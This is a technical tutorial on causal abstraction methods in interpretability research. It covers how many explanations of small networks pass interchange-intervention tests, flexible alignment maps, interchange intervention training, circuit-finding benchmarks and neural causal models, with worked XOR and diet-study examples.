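Wu and colleagues recommend learning alignments from many examples and testing them on separate ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* recommends reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating interventions in varied contexts. Together with the tests in the experiments above, this gives a researcher several ways to examine a successful intervention:

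| Check | What it can catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new examples | a direction that fits only the training pairs | dormant pathways and parasites can generalise |
| Compare the algorithm with ordinary outputs | a variable such as gender controlling the verb | the carry algorithm passes |
| Patch the whole component | an effect that the component doesn't have in normal runs | the component may also carry the real signal |
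| Remove the null-space part | reliance on a disconnected direction | a parasite may use information that matters elsewhere in the network |
| Compare with natural activations, including which units are on | hidden pathways | much divergence is harmless, and a parasite may end up near natural activations |
| Vary the context | dormant behavioural changes | nobody can try every context |
| Train the same kind of map on an implausible variable | a map that is too flexible | success doesn't prove that the plausible variable is spurious |
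| Plot the output across the learned coordinates | inputs that differ in one direction while the output changes in another | a plot covers only two dimensions |
| Erase the learned coordinates | coordinates that the network doesn't need | backup components can hide the damage |

Makelov and colleagues could also check their direction in the vector between layers against the circuit, which they already knew. They confirmed that the heads which pass on the name's position write to this direction. They also calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These results connect the learned direction to both the source of the information and the components that use it, which a high IIA alone can't do. However, this check isn't possible for most behaviours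 of language models, because their circuits aren't known.

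## How many explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass every check. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one value for it, or one class of equivalent values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

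### Every candidate for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They tried both of the ways researchers usually look for an explanation.

Starting from the network, they listed all the possible circuits, ran each one on its own, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or NOR. A reading is consistent if some threshold splits the unit's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's output, given the gates already assigned to the units that feed it.

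Starting from an algorithm, they took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of units that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each placement with interchange interventions and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| What they counted | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| circuits | 85 |
| readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
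| algorithms | 2 of the 2 tested |
| placements of those two algorithms | 159 |

The counting network from earlier shows where extra readings come from. Its unit h1 has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails because h2 is also an AND gate, and two copies of AND don't determine XOR. But even with h1 as OR, the output can be read as either "h1 and not h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". These differ only when h1 is off and h2 is on, which no input produces.

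We can produce that combination with an interchange intervention, by running the network on (0, 0) with h2 set to its value on (1, 1). The output is then −2. If outputs below one half count as 0, only "h1 and not h2" predicts this result. The 45,543 readings passed a test without interventions, so a stricter test might eliminate many of them, but the 159 placements also passed tests with interventions.

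Some of those placements may not really conflict. If one layer detects that both inputs are on and the next layer passes the result along unchanged, the variable has a perfect placement in each layer, and both are correct. Méloux and colleagues would still count the two placements as incompatible because they put the algorithm in different parts of the network. Interventions also rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR in another network of the same size, only four had a perfect placement.

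The number of explanations that pass the tests grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one gate reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

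Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than a completely different one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but anyone who thinks otherwise would need to explain why it goes away.

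### A map that can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has more freedom, because it can rotate the activations first. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in coordinates meant to match the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function at all. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under all interchange interventions, provided that:

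- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm, with one unit per variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in each layer
- the network solves the task

Both of our XOR networks break the rule against shared activations, so take a third one. Its hidden units copy the inputs, p = x1 and q = x2, and it outputs 1 if p and q differ by more than 0.5. The algorithm is

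B ← x1 AND x2  
y ← (x1 OR x2) AND NOT B

The network never computes B, but we can build a map that makes it look as if it did:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Re-express each hidden state as a pair (c, r) in which both coordinates are the input's number.
2. Let c stand for B, which is 1 if c is 4 and 0 otherwise.
3. Swap c between two runs. The result is a pair such as (4, 2), which no input produces, so the map can still send it to any unused hidden state.
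4. The pair identifies both inputs, since c came from the source and r from the base. Look up the algorithm's answer for that intervention, and send the pair to a hidden state from which the network gives that answer.

| Base | Source | (c, r) after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | (0, 1), unchanged |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 0 | (0.3, 0.3) |
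| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 | (0.2, 0.9) |

Filling in all 12 mixed pairs this way gives an IIA of 1. The map itself supplies the right answers, which it stores in a table. A different table would fit a different XOR algorithm to the same network.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. If the inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, a single real-valued coordinate can take a different value for each input. Uncountably many unused hidden states lead to any given output, so the map never runs out of them.

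The conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly gives every input its own activations, if we ignore rounding. Some models may be unable to output every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA (as in Mary, John, John, Mary). The flexible maps were reversible neural networks with up to eight layers, and such networks are always invertible.

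IIA reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not predict this, because it applies to networks that solve the task, and these models can't. Swapping activations between two identical inputs changes nothing, so no map can correct the answers an untrained model gives without intervention. The perfect score has to come from swaps between different sentences, where the map can supply the answer.

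In the largest model, the complexity of the map determined how early in training the algorithm fitted:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| reversible network, eight layers | near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| reversible network, four layers | similar, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| reversible network, one or two layers | perfect only later in training |
| linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

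The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, and the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy most closely. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map shows what the model has learned, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

On the hierarchical equality task, the choice of map changed the conclusion about a trained network. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, suggesting that the variables were no longer there. With flexible maps, it was near-perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored over 80 per cent in an untrained network. But the IIA for an algorithm that stores the first object stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers attributed this to a reversible network that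 was too small.

The resulting problem has been called the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can match the network to any algorithm. They have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. The same dispute arose earlier over probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself, and that dispute was never settled. Linear maps can also mislead, as the parasite features described earlier show.

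Testing on new material rules out some of these maps. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map's IIA was low because the map worked like a table of stored answers, with no entries for names missing from the training sentences.

### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are still inclined to count any such match as an implementation of the algorithm. In their view, causal explanation is mainly about control and answering what-if questions, and even a map that looks contrived provides both if it passes every interchange intervention.

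A circuit for the equality task illustrates this. It computes whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. That missing variable can be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the two computed values are equal. The circuit therefore implements the tree-shaped algorithm under a suitable map. The interventions are awkward, though, because changing the algorithm's variable for the first pair means replacing both of the circuit's functions.

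Geiger and colleagues then distinguish between implementing an algorithm and being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untried inputs and after further training. For example, a child who uses the general algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as the price-range task with the price in Turkish lira.

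This seems the right distinction, and the failure on new names supports it. Their other reassurance is weaker. They stress that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps hard to learn. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but for indirect objects, training produced perfect maps even in random models.

The two groups also read the evidence on linear maps differently. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means, because a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane even though it can't reduce the circle to a single direction.

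Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic view, that several explanations may be acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison only works for explanations that agree on every prediction, including those about interventions. The two readings of the counting network's output agree on every input but disagree when someone switches on h2 alone, so an engineer who plans to edit that unit has to choose between them.

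Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about proposals to judge interpretability by its success on practical test tasks. Success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if explanations that fail elsewhere would also fail on that task.

### Recodings that change nothing important

Some rival explanations differ only in how the same variables are represented. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which of these differences are harmless. They study representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Under certain assumptions, a method can recover every block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it, a property called block identifiability. Two training runs may therefore find the same block with different axes.

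Suppose each block corresponds to one variable of a high-level causal model, and the model is an exact constructive abstraction of the representation. We can apply any invertible function to the coordinates within each block and then reorder the coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every abstraction built on these blocks still holds after this change, as long as we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other invertible change invalidates at least one abstraction.

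A small example shows what goes wrong when a change mixes blocks. Let X1 and X2 be two bits, each a block of its own, and recode them as

Y1 = X1 XOR X2  
Y2 = X2

No information is lost. But X1 is now 0 exactly when Y1 equals Y2, so reading X1 requires both coordinates, and the intervention do(X1 = 0) has to copy the current value of Y2 into Y1 instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Mixing blocks sometimes does no harm. If a concept is the XOR of two bits in its block, XORing both bits with the same outside bit leaves the concept unchanged.

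The practical advice is to edit whole blocks rather than single coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by designing edits in a reference autoencoder and transferring them to other autoencoders. They started with ten others but excluded six that reconstructed the data too poorly. In the remaining four, the transferred edits produced outputs close to the correct ones, with a normalised error of at most 0.012.

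The theorem assumes the blocks, the high-level model and an exact match between them. It also covers only deterministic models and interventions that set entire blocks. It therefore reduces the number of explanations that count as different, but researchers can't use it to determine which of two genuinely different algorithms a network uses.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers can at least avoid claiming more than it supports. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every interpretability claim, the quantity it is about, the interventions that would determine this quantity, and the hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the evidence. They apply this to the earlier refusal example at each of Pearl's three levels. Here h stands for a layer's activations, h* for the values that an experimenter writes into them,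 and x₀ for one prompt on which the model wrongly complied.

| Level | What the researcher compares | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| association | P(refusal given h) with P(refusal) | refusal is decodable from this layer | this layer computes refusal |
| intervention | P(refusal given do(h = h*)) with P(refusal) | this change affects refusal on the prompts tested | this is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
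| counterfactual | the output on x₀ after setting h to h*, with the original output | this change would have produced a refusal in this run | the same change would work on other prompts |

Moving up a level does not make an explanation unique. If patching a set of components restores refusal, that set is enough to change the behaviour, but other sets may be too. In the XOR network, each of 85 circuits was enough on its own.

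Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often they went beyond what the methods supported. In about half, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method had reached, as in the claim that a patching experiment found "the circuit". The figure is rough because it depends on how the annotators assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, and many researchers use these verbs loosely.

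### Running the same case again

As mentioned earlier, Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But if someone claims that a particular change to one layer would have made the model refuse a particular prompt, a single new run on that prompt is enough to check. (If the model picks its words at random, the experimenter must also reuse the same random numbers.)

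The same test applies to one of their examples, "without these components, this output would have been different." They classify this as a counterfactual claim and say that it requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed. The computation graph is such a model. Experimenters get the average effect of a patch by computing the counterfactual for each prompt and then averaging, so for named activations, counterfactual claims are no harder to establish than interventional ones.

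Claims about concepts are different because they can be ambiguous about which activations to change. Suppose we ask what the counting network would have output on (0, 1) if it had registered that both inputs were on. Setting h2 to 1 and leaving h1 alone gives −1, while giving both units the values they have on (1, 1) gives 0. Both calculations are exact, but the question can be read either way. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has the same problem on a much larger scale. To answer it, we would need to know which activations amount to recognising harm, and several mappings between activations and that concept may pass the available tests.

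The obstacle, then, is identifying the variable, and controlled data can help. For example, prompts that vary in harmfulness but not in topic or tone would rule out some candidates.

### Errors from sampling

In a tiny network, researchers can run every possible intervention. In a language model they run a sample, and usually report a single number, such as an IIA of 0.90. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds a guaranteed margin of error. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the quantity to estimate is the average score over both. If the n tests are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by no more than

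√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.043, so the true IIA would lie between about 0.86 and 0.94. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 tests.

The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will report inflated scores too often. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that hold at every n simultaneously, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points:

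δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Replacing δ with δₙ more than doubles the margin at 1,000 tests, to 0.095. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. On circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 and on simplified image classifiers, the method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

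Researchers who find a failure often want to look for similar ones, which would bias a plain average of the results. The method allows this search if a fixed share of the tests still comes from the declared distribution. It gives less weight to the kinds of intervention that the search made more common, so the estimate still applies to the declared distribution.

The guarantee covers only the average score over the declared distribution of interventions. The wrong algorithm for the maximum network scored from 0.17 to 1.00, depending on which interventions were in the sample, and the method could certify each of those scores for the distribution that produced it. The method can also miss rare failures. Even 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

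Running more tests can't show whether the alignment is the right one, either. The lookup map for the copying network has an IIA of exactly 1 over all 16 combinations of base and source, so there is no sampling error, but the network never computes B.

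## Training a network to follow a given causal model

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher fixes the algorithm and the alignment, then changes the network's weights until it passes the interchange interventions. Nobody has to search for the variables afterwards, because the researcher has already decided where they will be. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment until the algorithm fits.

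### One training step

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a causal model C that solves the task, and one of its internal variables, V.
2. Choose the units Π(V) that are to hold V.
3. Take a base input b and a source input s. Run C on b with V set to its value on s. The answer is the training target.
4. Run the network on b with the units Π(V) set to their activations on s.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target.

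Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss for a network N with weights θ is

L(θ) = Σ Loss( C(b, with V from s), N_θ(b, with Π(V) from s) )

Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. Weights that come before the swap receive updates through both the base run and the source run.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example with a network that computes x1 AND x2:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2  
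h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2  
score = h1 + h2 − 1

The answer is 1 if the score is above zero, which is right for all four inputs. The causal model stores the two bits separately, and the alignment assigns the first bit to h1 and the second to h2. But each unit also carries a little of the other bit, and 6 of the 32 possible interventions fail.

One of the six has (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swaps the first bit. The causal model now has two 1s, so the target is 1. The network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.50, which gives a score of −0.05 and the answer 0. A single training step on this pair is enough to correct all six failures:

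| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| weight from x1 to h1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| weight from x2 to h2 | 0.50 | 0.5512 |
| the two cross-weights | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| output weights | 1, 1 | 1.0231, 1.0256 |
| constant in the score | −1 | −0.9488 |
| score for this intervention | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| interventions passed | 26 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The changes match a logistic loss and a step size of 0.1. The cross-weights stay at 0.05, so h1 still carries some information about the second bit, but the other weights have grown enough that this no longer changes any answer.

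No input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.50. What such a combination should do in a network trained in the ordinary way is unclear. IIT trains the network on these combinations, which gives them a definite effect. The counterfactual latent loss described earlier instead keeps swapped activations close to natural ones.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the loss is zero, every term in the sum is zero, so the network gives the same output as the causal model for every pair of inputs included. If the sum covers all pairs, the causal model with all its internal variables except V removed is a causal abstraction of the network.

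This guarantee covers swapping V alone. It extends to swapping two variables at once from different sources only if the loss includes such swaps. In practice, the sum covers only a sample of training pairs, so experimenters still have to measure the network's behaviour on new inputs. The guarantee also does not cover interventions on units outside the alignment.

A logistic loss never reaches zero. The small network's output matches the causal model's under every intervention even though its loss is well above zero, so researchers still report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) after training.

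### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. Some digits never appeared in some positions during training (the top-right was never 1, 2 or 3), so the test required the network to handle familiar digits in new places. The causal model reads all four digits and looks up the selected one. They aligned its four variables with the four quadrants of an early layer in ResNet-18, an image classifier.

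| Training | Correct on the test (%) | IIA on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its quadrant | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| ordinary, plus images with swapped quadrants | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT, swapping only between matching positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| IIT, swapping between any positions | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT between any positions, plus predicting each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |

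IIT failed unless it swapped activations between positions. Presumably these swaps helped by putting a 2 from the bottom-left into the top-right, a case missing from the training data. Swapping parts of the images has a similar effect and worked nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from training on more combinations of digits and positions.

In the second task, a network received a command and a map and had to output the moves to carry out the command. IIT raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.7 to 65.7 per cent on unseen combinations of size and shape. For targets in an unseen direction, the share with IIT was only 0.3 per cent, or 14.7 per cent when the network also learned to predict the variables directly.

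The third task provides the best evidence that IIT changes the internal computation, because IIT and training on recombined sentences produced networks that answered almost identically, but only the IIT network followed the causal model. The task was the artificial version of natural language inference mentioned earlier, with BERT as the network. Training on recombined sentences gave perfect answers but a very low IIA, while IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100 per cent, provided that the variable was in the sixth layer or later.

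The choice of alignment mattered throughout. In the image classifier, for example, aligning the variables with layers near the output did not work.

IIT has since become a standard tool, and *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports it. Other researchers have used IIT to compress BERT into a smaller model and to teach models that read text in word pieces about the letters in those pieces, according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025).

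### A proxy that imitates another network

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* uses IIT to explain a network N without changing it, by training a second network P, the proxy, which starts as a copy of N. The paper uses restaurant reviews from CEBaB, which people had edited to change what they said about one aspect of a meal at a time. In BERT, each of the four aspects has its own 192 numbers in the tenth layer.

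Let x be a review that praises the food, x′ the same review rewritten to criticise it, and s any other review that criticises the food. The proxy has two main objectives:

- P's rating of x should match N's rating of x.
- P's rating of x, with the food activations copied from s, should match N's rating of x′.

In the second objective, only the copied activations indicate that the food is now bad, so the proxy must learn to store information about food in them. To explain N's rating of a new review, a researcher swaps the food activations and gets the predicted change in the rating, without needing a rewritten text.

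A simpler version adds a special token to the input to describe the change. It did about as well on human-written edits as the version with swaps, but it doesn't tie any concept to a specific part of the network.

These are the average errors in the predicted effects, where lower is better, for the version with swaps:

| Network explained | Best earlier method | GPT-3 rewrites the review | Proxy explains N | Proxy explains itself |
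|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| LSTM, an older type of network | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

For BERT, the error fell from 0.74 to 0.45. The earlier methods didn't train on rewritten reviews, but adding those reviews to one of the best barely improved it, so the extra data can't account for most of the gain.

The proxy P is useful for predicting how N would respond to a different review, but such a prediction is a claim about N's inputs and outputs. Neither objective requires P to compute its ratings the way N does, and the second forces P to store concepts in places where N may not store them. Swapping activations in P therefore isn't evidence about N's internal states, for the same reason that the counting network can't explain the difference network. The swaps also predict P's own behaviour better than N's, as the last column of the table shows.

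The researchers suggest replacing N with the proxy, which rates reviews about as well, so that the explanation is about the network in use. The explanation would still be imperfect. When they traced which words affected the rating through the service activations, "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, but so did "delicious", which describes food.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) claims that a proxy can yield faithful explanations in plain English. The method starts with a frozen classifier of images and text, such as one that detects offensive memes. A language model turns the classifier's internal representation into a written explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers has to recover the original prediction from the language model's output. Interchange intervention training (IIT) makes the copy respond to swapped internal values as the original does.

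The proof that the whole system is a causal abstraction of the classifier relies on the language model and its connecting layers passing the representation through unchanged. It covers the numbers that reach the copy, not the sentence, which is all a user sees. The language model learned to write that sentence from human explanations of the same examples, and the sentence could omit the classifier's real reason even if the numbers preserved it.

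### Units outside the alignment

IIT swaps only the units that the researcher has aligned with a variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that the other units can still take part in the computation. They illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three units. Suppose the units are

a = 3x  
c = x  
d = −x  
y = a + c + d + 2

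and only a is in the alignment. With x = 1 as the base and x = 2 as the source, swapping a gives 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8, the correct answer for the source. The same holds for every pair, so the loss is zero. Yet swapping c alone changes the output from 5 to 6, although c is supposed to play no part.

A unit that simply carried the base's answer to the output would not escape in this way, because swapping a would leave part of that answer in place. The units that escape either cancel each other, as c and d do, or come after a and pass its value on. If the causal model has another path from the input to the output, units outside the alignment may also carry the information on that path.

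Gupta and colleagues trained transformers on 16 small tasks until their IIA was 100 per cent, and found that many components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Their remedy, strict IIT, adds a second loss that penalises the network if swapping a component outside the alignment stops the output from being the correct answer for the base input. After this training, components outside the circuit had little effect when replaced with values from other inputs or with averages, but they did have an effect when set to zero. This may not be a serious failure, because the strict loss allows a component to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. But the circuit is therefore known only for certain kinds of intervention.

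### Testing circuit-finding methods on known circuits

With strict IIT, researchers can train networks whose circuits they already know, then check whether a circuit-finding method recovers them. The program Tracr can compile a simple algorithm into the weights of a transformer, but most of those weights are zero, unlike in any trained network. Gupta and colleagues used the compiled transformers as causal models and trained new transformers to follow them. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. Their benchmark contains 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects.

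On the 16 main networks, ACDC, which tests connections by patching, was clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, partly based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from the version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points, while plain attribution patching did poorly.

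The training may have caused that last result. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks are very small, perhaps because the networks were trained to perfect accuracy, and plain attribution patching relies on the gradient at a single point. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks can't be trusted on large ones. But a method might fail here because of the unusual gradients and still work on a normally trained network.

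Later tests on these networks suggest that circuit-finding methods more often miss real connections than include spurious ones. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missing connections made up 72 per cent of errors for plain attribution patching, 75 per cent for the refinement and 81 per cent for the paper's own method. These shares depend on how many connections each method keeps.

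*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the known circuits to predict the circuits of other networks. In the median of 16 held-out cases, it ranked a true connection above a false one 94.6 per cent of the time. A method that learns from each network separately, without seeing any known circuits, reached 95.0 per cent, so training on the known circuits gave no clear advantage.

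They also tried to create networks for 30 more programs with strict IIT, but 21 of the trained networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and only eight were usable. Gupta and colleagues had trained networks for 59 programs from the same collection, so the new programs may have been harder or the settings less well chosen. Training can also be slow. Mueller and colleagues needed 70 hours on one high-end processor to train the artificial network in their benchmark, which has six layers with four attention heads each. All these networks are tiny and perform one task each, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

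### When the causal model is wrong or missing

Esponera and Cinà used IIT to train a network to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes up to two hours after breakfast. Their causal model was a simulator of glucose and insulin in the body, and they trained the network to follow the same causal structure, with one module for each of the simulator's 13 variables.

The researchers first removed the simulator's feedback loops to suit the method. Without the loops, IIT gave lower average errors than ordinary training at all four prediction times, though the results of individual runs overlapped and the researchers could not test for statistical significance. With the loops restored, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time. Their best network for the full simulator had a mean squared error of 1,521 at two hours, compared with 1,081 for the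 best published model, which its developers had tested on different patients. IIT therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it does not reliably improve it either.

The loss never reached zero. It was highest for the modules that represent glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, so the researchers can at least see where the network differs most from the simulator.

Esponera and Cinà also warn that IIT imposes a false causal model as readily as a true one. If the simulator were wrong about how insulin acts, a well-trained network would reproduce the error. An explanation based on the simulator would then be accurate about the network but not about the patient. Their experiment couldn't reveal such an error because the simulator also generated the patients' data.

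Nobody has a causal model to impose for much of what language models do. Two recent methods require less prior knowledge, but neither fully replaces a causal model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore, 2026) finds directions in a frozen language model from a declaration, which a person must still supply, of how the answer should change. It takes the expected answers from the model itself instead of an algorithm, and it matched supervised alignment on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the learner is given no causal model and learns to predict the effects of interventions from those it has observed. Such predictions could show which parts matter, but a person would still have to work out what those parts represent.

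## Neural networks as the equations of a causal model

Interchange intervention training starts from an ordinary network and relies on the loss to make it follow a causal model. Another approach builds the causal graph into the architecture. Each variable has its own small network, and these networks are connected only where the graph has an arrow. The graph's variables usually describe the world the data come from, such as diet and blood pressure.

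### One small network for each variable

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, call such a system a neural causal model (NCM). It is an SCM with a particular kind of equation:

- A feedforward network computes each variable.
- Its inputs are the variable's parents in the graph and random numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for background factors.
- If two variables have a hidden common cause, their networks share a random number.

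The theory covers graphs without cycles and variables with finitely many values.

The paper's running example is an invented study in which D is 1 for people who eat a lot of vegetables and B is 1 for people with high blood pressure. Diet affects blood pressure, and a hidden factor affects both. One NCM for this study has a single random number U, which goes into both networks. The networks divide the range of U into six parts:

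| Share of U's range | D | B |
|---|---|---|
| 16/256 | 0 | always 0 |
| 18/256 | 0 | same as D |
| 30/256 | 0 | opposite of D |
| 48/256 | 0 | always 1 |
| 54/256 | 1 | same as D |
| 90/256 | 1 | opposite of D |

To sample a person, we draw U, run the network for D, and pass D and U to the network for B. Of the people with D = 1, 54/144, or 37.5%, have high blood pressure.

To intervene with do(D = 1), we replace the network for D with the constant 1 and keep the network for B unchanged. B is then 1 in the parts with shares of 18, 48 and 54, so the probability of high blood pressure is 120/256, or about 0.469.

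One counterfactual question is whether someone who eats few vegetables and has high blood pressure would still have had high blood pressure on the other diet. Only the parts with shares of 30 and 48 fit this person. With D set to 1, blood pressure stays high only in the part with a share of 48, so the probability is 48/78, or 0.615.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

Xia and colleagues prove that for every SCM of the kind they consider, some NCM gives the same answers at all three of Pearl's levels. They built the NCM above to match an SCM with four separate background factors, and it does so with only one random number.

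Building it required the original SCM, but a researcher usually has only records. The paper's *neural causal hierarchy theorem* shows that for almost every SCM, an NCM can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about interventions, so using a larger network or collecting more records does not solve the problem.

Two models with two variables each are enough to see why:

Model 1: X ← U_X, Y ← X XOR U_Y  
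Model 2: Y ← U_Y, X ← Y XOR U_X

In each model, the first variable is a fair coin toss, and the second copies it three times out of four. Both models therefore produce the same data:

| X | Y | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/8 |

Under do(X = 1), Y is 1 with probability 3/4 in Model 1. In Model 2, Y does not depend on X, so the probability stays at 1/2. Small networks can represent either pair of equations exactly, and the training loss would be the same for both.

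Hidden common causes make matters worse. Xia and colleagues give four NCMs that all reproduce the diet data exactly:

| Model | P(B = 1) under do(D = 1) | Effect of vegetables on blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| no hidden common cause | 0.375 | lower it |
| blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | none |
| hidden cause that makes the answer as high as possible | 0.648 | raise it |
| hidden cause that makes the answer as low as possible | 0.211 | lower it |

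None of them gives the true answer, 0.469.

### What the graph restores

Suppose a doctor tells the researchers that diet affects blood pressure and that the two may have a hidden common cause. The graph of these assumptions rules out the model in which blood pressure affects diet, but the other three remain, so the answer could be anything from 0.211 to 0.648.

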